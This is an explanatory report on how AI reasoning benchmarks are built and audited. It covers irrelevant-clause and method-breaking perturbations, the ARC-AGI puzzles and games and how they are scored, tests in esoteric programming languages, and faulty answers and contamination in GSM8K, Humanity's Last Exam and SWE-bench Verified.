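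Recall of answers can't explain these falls, because an irrelevant clause doesn't change the correct answer, and a model that had memorized that answer would still be correct. GSM-NoOp tests whether a model can identify the relevant facts. That is part of reasoning, but the test is fair only if the added facts are clearly irrelevant. People rarely mention a detail for no reason, and school problems usually include only the numbers the pupil needs, so a model that tries to use every number may be following a sensible convention.

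In March 2026, researchers repeated the experiment to see whether ambiguity had caused the drop in scores. Apple had never released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause meant to be irrelevant for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic variants, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, the models' scores dropped about as much as in the original study. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant, and kept only the 117 judged truly irrelevant. One of these said that some of the boys in the problem were siblings of some of the girls. A typical rejected clause said that a later review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which would plausibly change the points total.

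On the 117 clearly irrelevant clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the researchers used the version current at the time of Apple's study. Progress in models therefore can't explain why its drop disappeared, so the wording of the clauses must matter a great deal.

The replication has several weaknesses. Nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous. The two auditing models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, often disagreed. One kept 12% of the clauses and the other 36%, and their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The main result still holds with either model's selection. The sample is also small. A model that scores about 95% has a standard error of 2 points on 117 questions, so the replication could miss a real fall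 of a few points.

The selection is also somewhat circular, because a clause that one language model readily recognises as irrelevant is probably easy for others to ignore. People might have kept harder clauses that are just as irrelevant, possibly including the kiwi clause, since few readers would think that a small kiwi doesn't count. Ambiguity probably explains much of the original fall in scores, but some of the published mistakes were plain errors.

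### When the old method no longer works

A model may have memorised a method without memorising the answer. Changing only the numbers in a problem won't reveal this, because the old method still works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore alters 279 of the hardest MATH problems in two ways. Simple changes keep the original method valid, while hard changes alter the text just as little but make that method fail. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the changes, and a second annotator checked each answer.

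One original problem has ten people sitting at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random to give presentations, and asks for the probability that the three were sitting next to each other. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. The hard version asks for the probability that the first presenter sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be the one in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. In the published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that all three had to be sitting together but did not account for the order, and answered 1/12. It got the problem right in half of 20 attempts.

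| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard changes than on the original problems. But the new problems are also harder mathematics, as Huang and colleagues say. For example, the annotators often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error. A good mathematician would also score lower on the new problems, but nobody measured by how much.

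To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all to problems whose original or simple version the model had solved. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation, by which they mean applying a familiar method without checking that it still fits. With such small samples, the true figure for o1-mini could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. Deciding why a model made a mistake also takes judgement, since a hasty reader who had never seen the original could misread the seating problem in the same way.

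Even so, a model that answers 1/12 has failed to account for a condition stated in the question, which is a failure of reasoning whatever its cause. Including the original problem and its solution in the prompt sometimes made performance worse, because models copied the method from the example. The simple changes had no clear effect on o1-mini. It could adapt a familiar method to new values but was worse at recognizing when that method no longer applied.

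### Removing the right answer

Multiple-choice questions often have no numbers to change, but another alteration works in any subject. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. A model can't pick this option by associating it with the question, so it has to reject the others.

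The experiment used MMLU and UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance questions that has never been public. The table gives accuracy in English for some of the models.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU, altered | Private exam | Private exam, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
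| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 29% | 52% | 26% |

Models lost an average of 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the private exam, with individual losses from 10% to 93%. The journal version, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026), concludes that high accuracy hides weaknesses in reasoning and that models trained to reason lose less.

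Memorised questions can hardly explain why models lost half their score on the private exam, which was never published. At most, leaked questions account for the extra 7 points lost on MMLU, and the two tests also differ in subject and difficulty. The translations don't point to memorisation either. Average losses were slightly larger in translation for both tests, whereas the earlier version of the study predicted larger losses in each test's original language, where models are more likely to have seen the questions.

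Most of the fall must come from something other than memory. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the roughly 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been choosing the new option less often than chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that this is because exam writers often include "none of the others" but rarely make it the correct answer. A model that has learned this pattern will lose marks even on subjects where it otherwise does well.

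The altered questions are also harder. Someone who recognises the right option can ignore the rest, but choosing "none of the other answers" means rejecting all of them. A model that correctly rejects each wrong option 90% of the time will reject all three only 73% of the time. Some questions may also have become ambiguous. If a question asks for the best of four explanations, removing the best one makes the runner-up a defensible choice. The researchers excluded questions whose options already included phrases such as "all of the above", but that filter wouldn't remove these ambiguous questions.

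The models' losses are hard to compare. Llama 2 7B lost 27.5% of its MMLU score, less than GPT-4o, but it had started not far above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. The prompts also didn't ask models to reason step by step, but DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini do so by default, which gave them a chance to go through the options one at a time. Their smaller losses may be better evidence that working through a problem helps, as Wei and colleagues found in 2022, than that the other models had been reciting memorized answers.

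### Consistency in newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Better models may cope with small changes, as the figures for GPT-4o and o1-mini suggest. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested this on nine more recent open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They took 100 questions from each of six tests, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science, and posed each question in 24 ways by paraphrasing it, changing the examples in the prompt, adding random characters or raising the temperature. A model counted as consistent on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

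Consistency rose with accuracy, which accounted for 92.4% of its variation across models and tests. When asked whether film reviewers liked the films they reviewed, the models scored between 95% and 97% and were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it, and that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness separately.

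The first part of this conclusion seems broadly right, but the comparison with chance makes it look stronger than it is. The comparison assumes that a model with 96% accuracy has a 96% chance of answering any question correctly each time, so it would get only 38% of the questions right 24 times in a row. But questions vary in difficulty. If most reviews are easy for a model and a few are hard, it will be consistent on the easy ones without any special robustness. Consistency also depends on more than accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

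The strongest models also have this weakness, but to a lesser degree. The top five in Kelly and colleagues' test all scored lower when they had to answer every repeat and close variant of a question correctly.

Consistency is also weak evidence about whether a model is relying on memory. All 24 versions of a question have the same correct answer, so a model that recalls the answer can be perfectly consistent. Recall can persist when a question is paraphrased, as Lan and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-Math.

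### Separating memory from difficulty

Altering a known question can isolate the effect of a memorized answer only if the change makes that answer wrong and alters nothing else that would affect the score. Common alterations differ in how well they meet these two conditions.

| Alteration | Is a remembered answer still right? | Other reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or names | Yes | Sensitivity to wording |
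| New numbers | No | Larger or more awkward numbers |
| Extra clause that matters | No | More steps |
| Irrelevant clause | Yes | Doubt about whether it matters |
| Change that defeats the old method | No | Harder mathematics |
| "None of the other answers" | No | More options to reject, and a habit of avoiding this one |

Of these alterations, changing the numbers comes closest to a test for memorised answers, provided that testers keep the new numbers about as large as the old ones. The other alterations are better suited to finding weaknesses in reasoning than to finding memorised answers.

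Testers can also estimate the added difficulty directly, by making the same kind of change to questions that the model is less likely to have seen. If both sets become harder by the same amount, the difference between their falls in score is the effect of memory. MATH-Perturb allows this comparison because 164 of its problems come from MATH's training portion, which developers often train on, and 115 come from the test portion. The table uses Huang and colleagues' scores for the simple changes, and a negative fall means that the score rose.

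| Model | Fall on training problems (points) | Fall on test problems (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 25.0 | −2.6 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.8 | −1.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 7.9 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| o1-mini | 0.6 | −2.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.5 | 7.0 | −1.5 |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, had clearly memorised training problems. It solved 32.3% of them in their original form but only 7.3% after a simple change, about the same as its score on the test problems. For the other models, the differences are either borderline or could easily be due to chance, since the standard error is about 3 to 8 points depending on the model. The comparison would also miss any leak that affected the training and test problems equally, so it can't rule out that o1-mini was trained on the test problems.

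## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Remembered answers don't help when each question has its own rule that the test-taker must work out on the spot. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests this way to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded in 2024, now runs the tests.

### An ARC puzzle, worked through

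Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, followed by an input whose output the solver has to produce. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A simple made-up task might show these pairs:

- A red block of six cells on the left and a blue block of two on the right. The output is one red cell.
- A red block of four cells on the left and a blue block of nine on the right. The output is one blue cell.
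- A green block of five cells and three yellow blocks of two. The output is one green cell.

After the first pair, the rule could be "always red", "the colour on the left", "the colour that covers most cells" or "the colour of the largest block". The second pair rules out the first two. In the third, the output is green even though yellow covers six cells and green covers five, so the rule must be the colour of the largest block. If the last input has an orange block of eight cells and four grey blocks of three, the answer is one orange cell. A solver who chose the most common colour would answer grey.

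A language model gets the same grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. The next task has a different rule, so a stored answer to this one would not help with it. Practice on similar tasks might help, because many rules use the same few ideas, such as size, symmetry and containment.

### Three versions, from puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and people take about 30 seconds per task. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules or give shapes a symbolic meaning. People take about five minutes per task on this version.

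*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the third version, launched in March 2026, which replaces the puzzles with short games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning. The designers banned letters, numbers and pictures of real objects. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

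For all three versions, ARC Prize keeps the official test tasks off the web. It tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the companies' servers. Its testing policy requires the companies to agree not to retain the data, but the foundation accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It uses a second hidden set for its yearly contest. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 in each hidden set. In the first two versions, the public tasks closely resembled the hidden ones, so the designers of the third gave the hidden games different mechanics.

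The human baselines for the three ARC-AGI versions were measured differently. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and solved every task between them. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public and kept tasks that at least two people had solved. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them completed every level. For ARC-AGI-3, "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means that at least two of the ten people completed each game, and it would still be true if the other eight failed.

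### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

A model's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on how many levels it completes. Let *h* be the human baseline for a level, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed it, and *a* the number the model took. The score for the level, up to a cap slightly above 1, is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth, for a total of 15. A model that completes the first three levels using twice as many actions as a human gets 0.25 for each. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%, although it has completed 60% of the levels.

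This formula makes weak performance look even weaker. A model that completed only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as a human, would score 0.4%. The scores at launch were similar, at 0.1% to 0.5%.

The human figure of 100% isn't on the same scale as the models' scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a lower figure, but an average well below 100% is to be expected when many players fail to finish. Even against the lower figure, the gap between people and models in March 2026 was very large.

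### Scores from 2024 to 2026

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize's results page now lists ten models at 98.5%, so the test is saturated.

OpenAI released a different version of o3 in April 2025. It scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December (ARC Prize, 2025). GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November.

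ARC-AGI-3 scores rose even faster. The table shows results on the semi-private games. The standard setup is the same for every company's models, while the adapted setup uses each company's own system for managing long conversations.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
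| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from news reports. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, while Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gave 79% in November. The foundation's results page lists 97.7% for the same model without naming the setup, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini match their adapted scores, so the 97.7% is presumably an adapted score too.

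Claude's lead on the standard setup is uncertain because ARC Prize runs each test only once, and with 55 games the standard error of a score around 75% could be as large as 5.8 points.

### What the adapted setup changed

OpenAI investigated the setup after GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on what looked like simple games. The model reasons privately before each move, but the official software discarded that reasoning after every action and kept the moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part.

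OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the system summarised the record when it grew too long (a step called compaction) instead of cutting it off. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize had declined to use settings specific to one provider, but in September it began to report results from such a setup alongside the standard ones.

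These settings give the model no hints about the games and no way to run code, so it seems wrong to attribute the adapted score to outside tools rather than to the model and its memory system. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapted setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with human players. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, though it also rewards skill at writing notes to oneself. ARC Prize holds in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with the standard setup.

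The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the case. On the standard setup, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September with a new model. But the difference between 7.8% and 99.9% reflects changes to both the model and the setup.

Which setting helps most is less clear. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. At that setting there should have been little private reasoning to keep, so much of the gain may have come from a better record of the game.

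ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program to find paths, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers could not run code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% this way with no change to its parameters.

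That result is for the public games, which anyone can study in advance, and software that works on some games can fail on others. The foundation hired researchers to build setups around three public games, then tested them on the others. A setup from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it.

### General ability or practice on similar puzzles

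Scores may have risen because models have become better at working out new rules, or because developers trained them on so many similar puzzles that few of the hidden ones were really new.

ARC Prize believes that the second has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, "either incidentally or intentionally". A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers with a program, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. This is soft contamination on a very large scale, because the model would have practised on puzzles very similar to most of the hidden ones, even though those stayed secret.

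The foundation's published evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning that matches 3 with green and 6 with magenta. ARC uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The model's training data clearly included ARC material, which is unsurprising because the test has been public since 2019. This doesn't show that the model was trained on millions of invented puzzles or that its score depended on them.

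Specialised systems provide better evidence that practice could produce high scores. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch using only ARC puzzles. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test without any general knowledge, but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A team from NVIDIA then won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest with 24%, using a 4-billion-parameter model and many machine-made puzzles. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, using a system that runs offline and so doesn't rely on a leading commercial model. These results don't prove that the commercial models got their scores in the same way.

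Scores for the early version of o3 also suggest that practice helped only to a limited extent. OpenAI had trained the model on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and it scored at least 75.7% on that test. But ARC Prize estimated that it would score only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, which had the same format. ARC-AGI-2 was harder for people too, but they could still solve it.

Current models show a similar split between puzzles and games. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, both score 96.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on those in ARC-AGI-2. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small scores 2.6%. Different setups may account for part of this gap, though it is larger than the 37-point difference that setup made for GPT-6 Astra. The scoring formula also exaggerates the gap. Even so, a score above 80%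 on the puzzles is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

The strongest case for general ability comes from ARC-AGI-3 itself. Only 25 games are public, and a model playing a hidden game has to discover the rules by acting. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which rules out blind trial and error. In its notes, it used its own compact code to record where objects were, what the controls did and the order of planned moves. Memorized solutions can't explain such results unless the hidden games leaked.

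A model could still have practised on invented games, and outsiders can't check whether it did. ARC Prize tries to detect overfitting by comparing scores on public and hidden tasks, but that comparison is hard to interpret here because the launch report describes the hidden games as harder than the public ones, while the foundation's current policy describes them as easier. A model that had practised on thousands of invented games would still have to work out the rules of the next one, so it would have learned something more general than a set of answers. But the skill might not extend beyond small games with fixed rules and a definite way to win. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive and says the key question is how robustly it can build models of a game. ARC Prize sees meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model has general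 intelligence.

Practice probably explains a good part of the rise on the first two tests, but the results on the third are hard to explain without a real improvement in the models' ability to learn new rules. Scores on a new format would be better evidence than higher scores on an old one, because narrow practice should not carry over. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, but that test will require models to invent ideas, so low first scores could also mean that it measures a different ability.

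### Programs in obscure languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve ordinary programming problems in five languages that hardly anyone uses. Programmers invented these languages as jokes or curiosities, and developers have no commercial reason to train models on them. All five can in principle express any program that Python can.

The 80 problems span four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. A solution counts only if it gives exactly the right output in six test cases. Sharma and Chopra put the language's documentation in the prompt and tried five prompting methods. The simplest gave the model one attempt. Others added three solved examples, or let the model see error messages and revise its program up to five times. The five models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

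| Language | What a program looks like | Public repositories on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that move along a row of numbers and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, read in any direction | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1.2% |
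| Shakespeare | Dialogue from a play | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 had the best result, solving nine of 80 problems in Befunge-98. Without error messages, models solved only problems from the easiest level, and the solved examples raised scores by just 0.8 points on average. Sharma and Chopra conclude that models struggle to apply their problem-solving outside the languages they were trained on.

The comparison with Python is imperfect because a problem that is easy in Python can be hard in these languages. In Brainfuck, `[->+<]` adds one stored number to the next. But if a user types 12, the program receives the character codes for "1" and "2", so it must also convert them into a number and later convert the sum back into digits. Python has built-in commands for both conversions. A good programmer with only the manual would also find this slow and make mistakes.

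The scarcity of public code doesn't fully explain the pattern of scores. Befunge-98 has far fewer public repositories than Brainfuck, but models did better in it. Whitespace has more than ten times as many as Shakespeare, but no model solved a single problem in Whitespace. The design of the language must matter too. To write Whitespace, a model has to produce long runs of invisible characters without error, which isn't what people usually mean by reasoning.

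Sharma and Chopra conclude from their analysis of errors that the bottleneck is familiarity with the language. In the rarest languages, models mostly failed to write valid programs, while in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 they more often wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. Yet the prompt included the documentation, so a model that could learn a language from its manual had the information it needed. The low scores are therefore evidence that models are weak at learning from instructions, which is close to what Chollet wanted to measure. They are much weaker evidence that models solve the Python versions by recall, because a model might understand the algorithm but fail to express it in Whitespace.

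The scores may also be out of date. GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, and OpenAI's models reached nearly 100% about six months later. Testing newer models on EsoLang-Bench would help show whether that improvement extends beyond games, especially if experienced programmers attempted the same problems using the same manuals.

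## Audits of the tests: wrong answers, faulty grading and inconsistent results

Features of a test that have nothing to do with reasoning can lower a model's score, as the invisible characters of Whitespace may have done. Ordinary benchmarks also have faults, which auditors find by rechecking the questions, stored answers and grading programs.

These faults can push a score in either direction. A model that answers correctly loses a mark if the stored answer is wrong or the grader insists on an unstated detail. A model that answers incorrectly gains one if the grader accepts incomplete work, or if the model has memorised a wrong stored answer. Let *ρ* be the share of faulty questions, *a* the share of sound questions that the model gets right, and *q* the share of faulty questions on which it gets the mark anyway. Its score is

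$$s = (1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,q$$

If 5% of the questions are faulty, a model that never makes a mistake can score anywhere from 95% to 100%, depending on how many of its answers to the faulty questions are marked correct. This matters little when models' scores range from 20% to 80%, but it can decide which model ranks first when the top scores are close to 100%.

### Faulty questions in GSM8K

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked parts of 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong stored answers and removed badly written questions. In one GSM8K problem, there are ten stalls of 20 cows each, a farmer divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls", and the solver must find how many cows are in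 eight of them. The answer is 176 if there are twenty stalls and 192 if there are ten.

Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 questions from a random sample of 300 GSM8K questions and corrected the answer to one more. Those 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although the paper's text puts the share of errors at 5%. Other checks found fewer problems. *KisMATH* (2025) took 1,000 GSM8K test problems, checked the cases where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the stored answer, and found nine ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers, or 2% in total. Cobbe and colleagues' original check had found disagreement on 1.7%. But *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which had help from a psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment, found invalid GSM8K questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

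The auditors probably disagree because many of these questions are flawed but still have an obvious intended answer. The 24 models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made an average of 10.1 errors on the original sample and 5.2 on the cleaned one. On average, they therefore made about five errors on the 27 faulty questions and gave the stored answer to the other 22 or so. The models may usually have read the questions as their writers intended, and they may also have remembered some of the answers.

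A few such questions can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all 273 sound questions correctly and matches the stored answer on 15 of the 27 faulty ones, for a score of 96.0%. A second model gets six of the sound questions wrong but matches the stored answer on 23 of the faulty ones, so it scores 96.7% and ranks higher despite being less accurate.

Faulty questions can also hide real mistakes, because developers tend to blame the last few errors on the test. On the cleaned sample, every model still made at least one error. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded a whole number up to the next one. In one problem, 67 classrooms of 66 students travel in buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, but then answered 738, with the explanation that a fraction of a bus was impossible. On similar problems whose answers were prime numbers,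 it made this mistake about 20% of the time.

Chance still affects scores on a cleaned test. DeepSeek-R1 made one error on the 274 remaining questions and the November version of GPT-4o made seven. If they missed no question in common, two equally good models would split those eight errors at least this unevenly about 7% of the time. The full revised test set, GSM8K-Platinum (2025), allows firmer comparisons because it has many more questions. Auditors also make mistakes. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with an earlier revision of MMLU, they found a question where the earlier reviewer had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

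### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Expert questions are harder to check than school arithmetic. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for research, found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers had asked reviewers to spend only a few minutes on each question and had not required a full check of its accuracy. When Scale AI later ran its own check on a similar set of questions, experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% under a stricter rule.

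The organisers preferred questions that leading models got wrong, which would have made this problem worse, because a model will nearly always be marked wrong if the stored answer is wrong. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong stored answers, and that models correctly answer 80% of the rest. Keeping only the questions marked wrong would leave all 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the other 950, raising the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

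*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It approved 668 unchanged, revised and approved 1,143, and labelled the other 689 uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong, so the original test understated what models could do.

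The 27% figure probably understates how many of the original questions were sound, because the researchers also recorded faults in the published explanations, such as redundant steps, which have no effect on scores. They marked questions as uncertain when they lacked the expertise to settle them, and attempted repairs only in mathematics and some of the sciences. The overall gain in scores is a better guide to the scale of the problem. If it came entirely from questions with faulty wording or answers, those questions made up between 18% and 33% of the test, which is in line with the other two audits.

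Part of the gain may also come from how the researchers made the revisions. Zhai and colleagues, who work at Qwen's developer, Alibaba, used language models to check answers and suggest repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but checking for disagreement between models and the answer key is more likely to reveal errors in the key that lower models' scores than errors that raise them.

### SWE-bench Verified

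Programming benchmarks have no single stored answer, since a bug can have many correct fixes. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model is given a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. A program runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

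The tests often rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each. It released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon routinely included this score in their announcements, and the record reached 80.9%. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting the score and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination.

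OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the report never mentions |
| Tests check for features the report leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix solved three problems, but the report describes only one |
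| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

A programmer who fixed the first problem but gave the function another name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had difficulty solving, which are the ones most likely to have faulty tests. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the record was already within three points of that. But some models were passing tasks that should have been almost impossible, which suggests contamination.

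GPT-5.2 solved 31 of these nearly impossible tasks. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the report didn't clearly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so it had evidently learned about the fix from its training data.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they remembered. The published examples include all three:

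- GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact change to the code from a short piece of the problem report.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and the method involved in another fix, and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, supplied details of the report and the lines that the fix had changed.

These examples are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the fixes. They don't show how many, because OpenAI chose the examples by hand and gave no count of affected tasks. GPT-5 could also see the correct fix while asking the questions, although a second model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. The examples also don't show that anyone trained on the benchmark itself, since the fixes are part of popular public projects, which developers have good reason to use as training data.

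The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires a function name that the report never mentions, a capable model that hasn't seen the published fix may fail, while one that remembers it can pass. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. That is plausible for the last few points but much less so for the earlier rise, since most of the tasks were outside the audit and o3 had solved them consistently. Recall may have helped with those tasks too.

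### SWE-bench Pro, the recommended successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases, with no model reproducing a complete fix.

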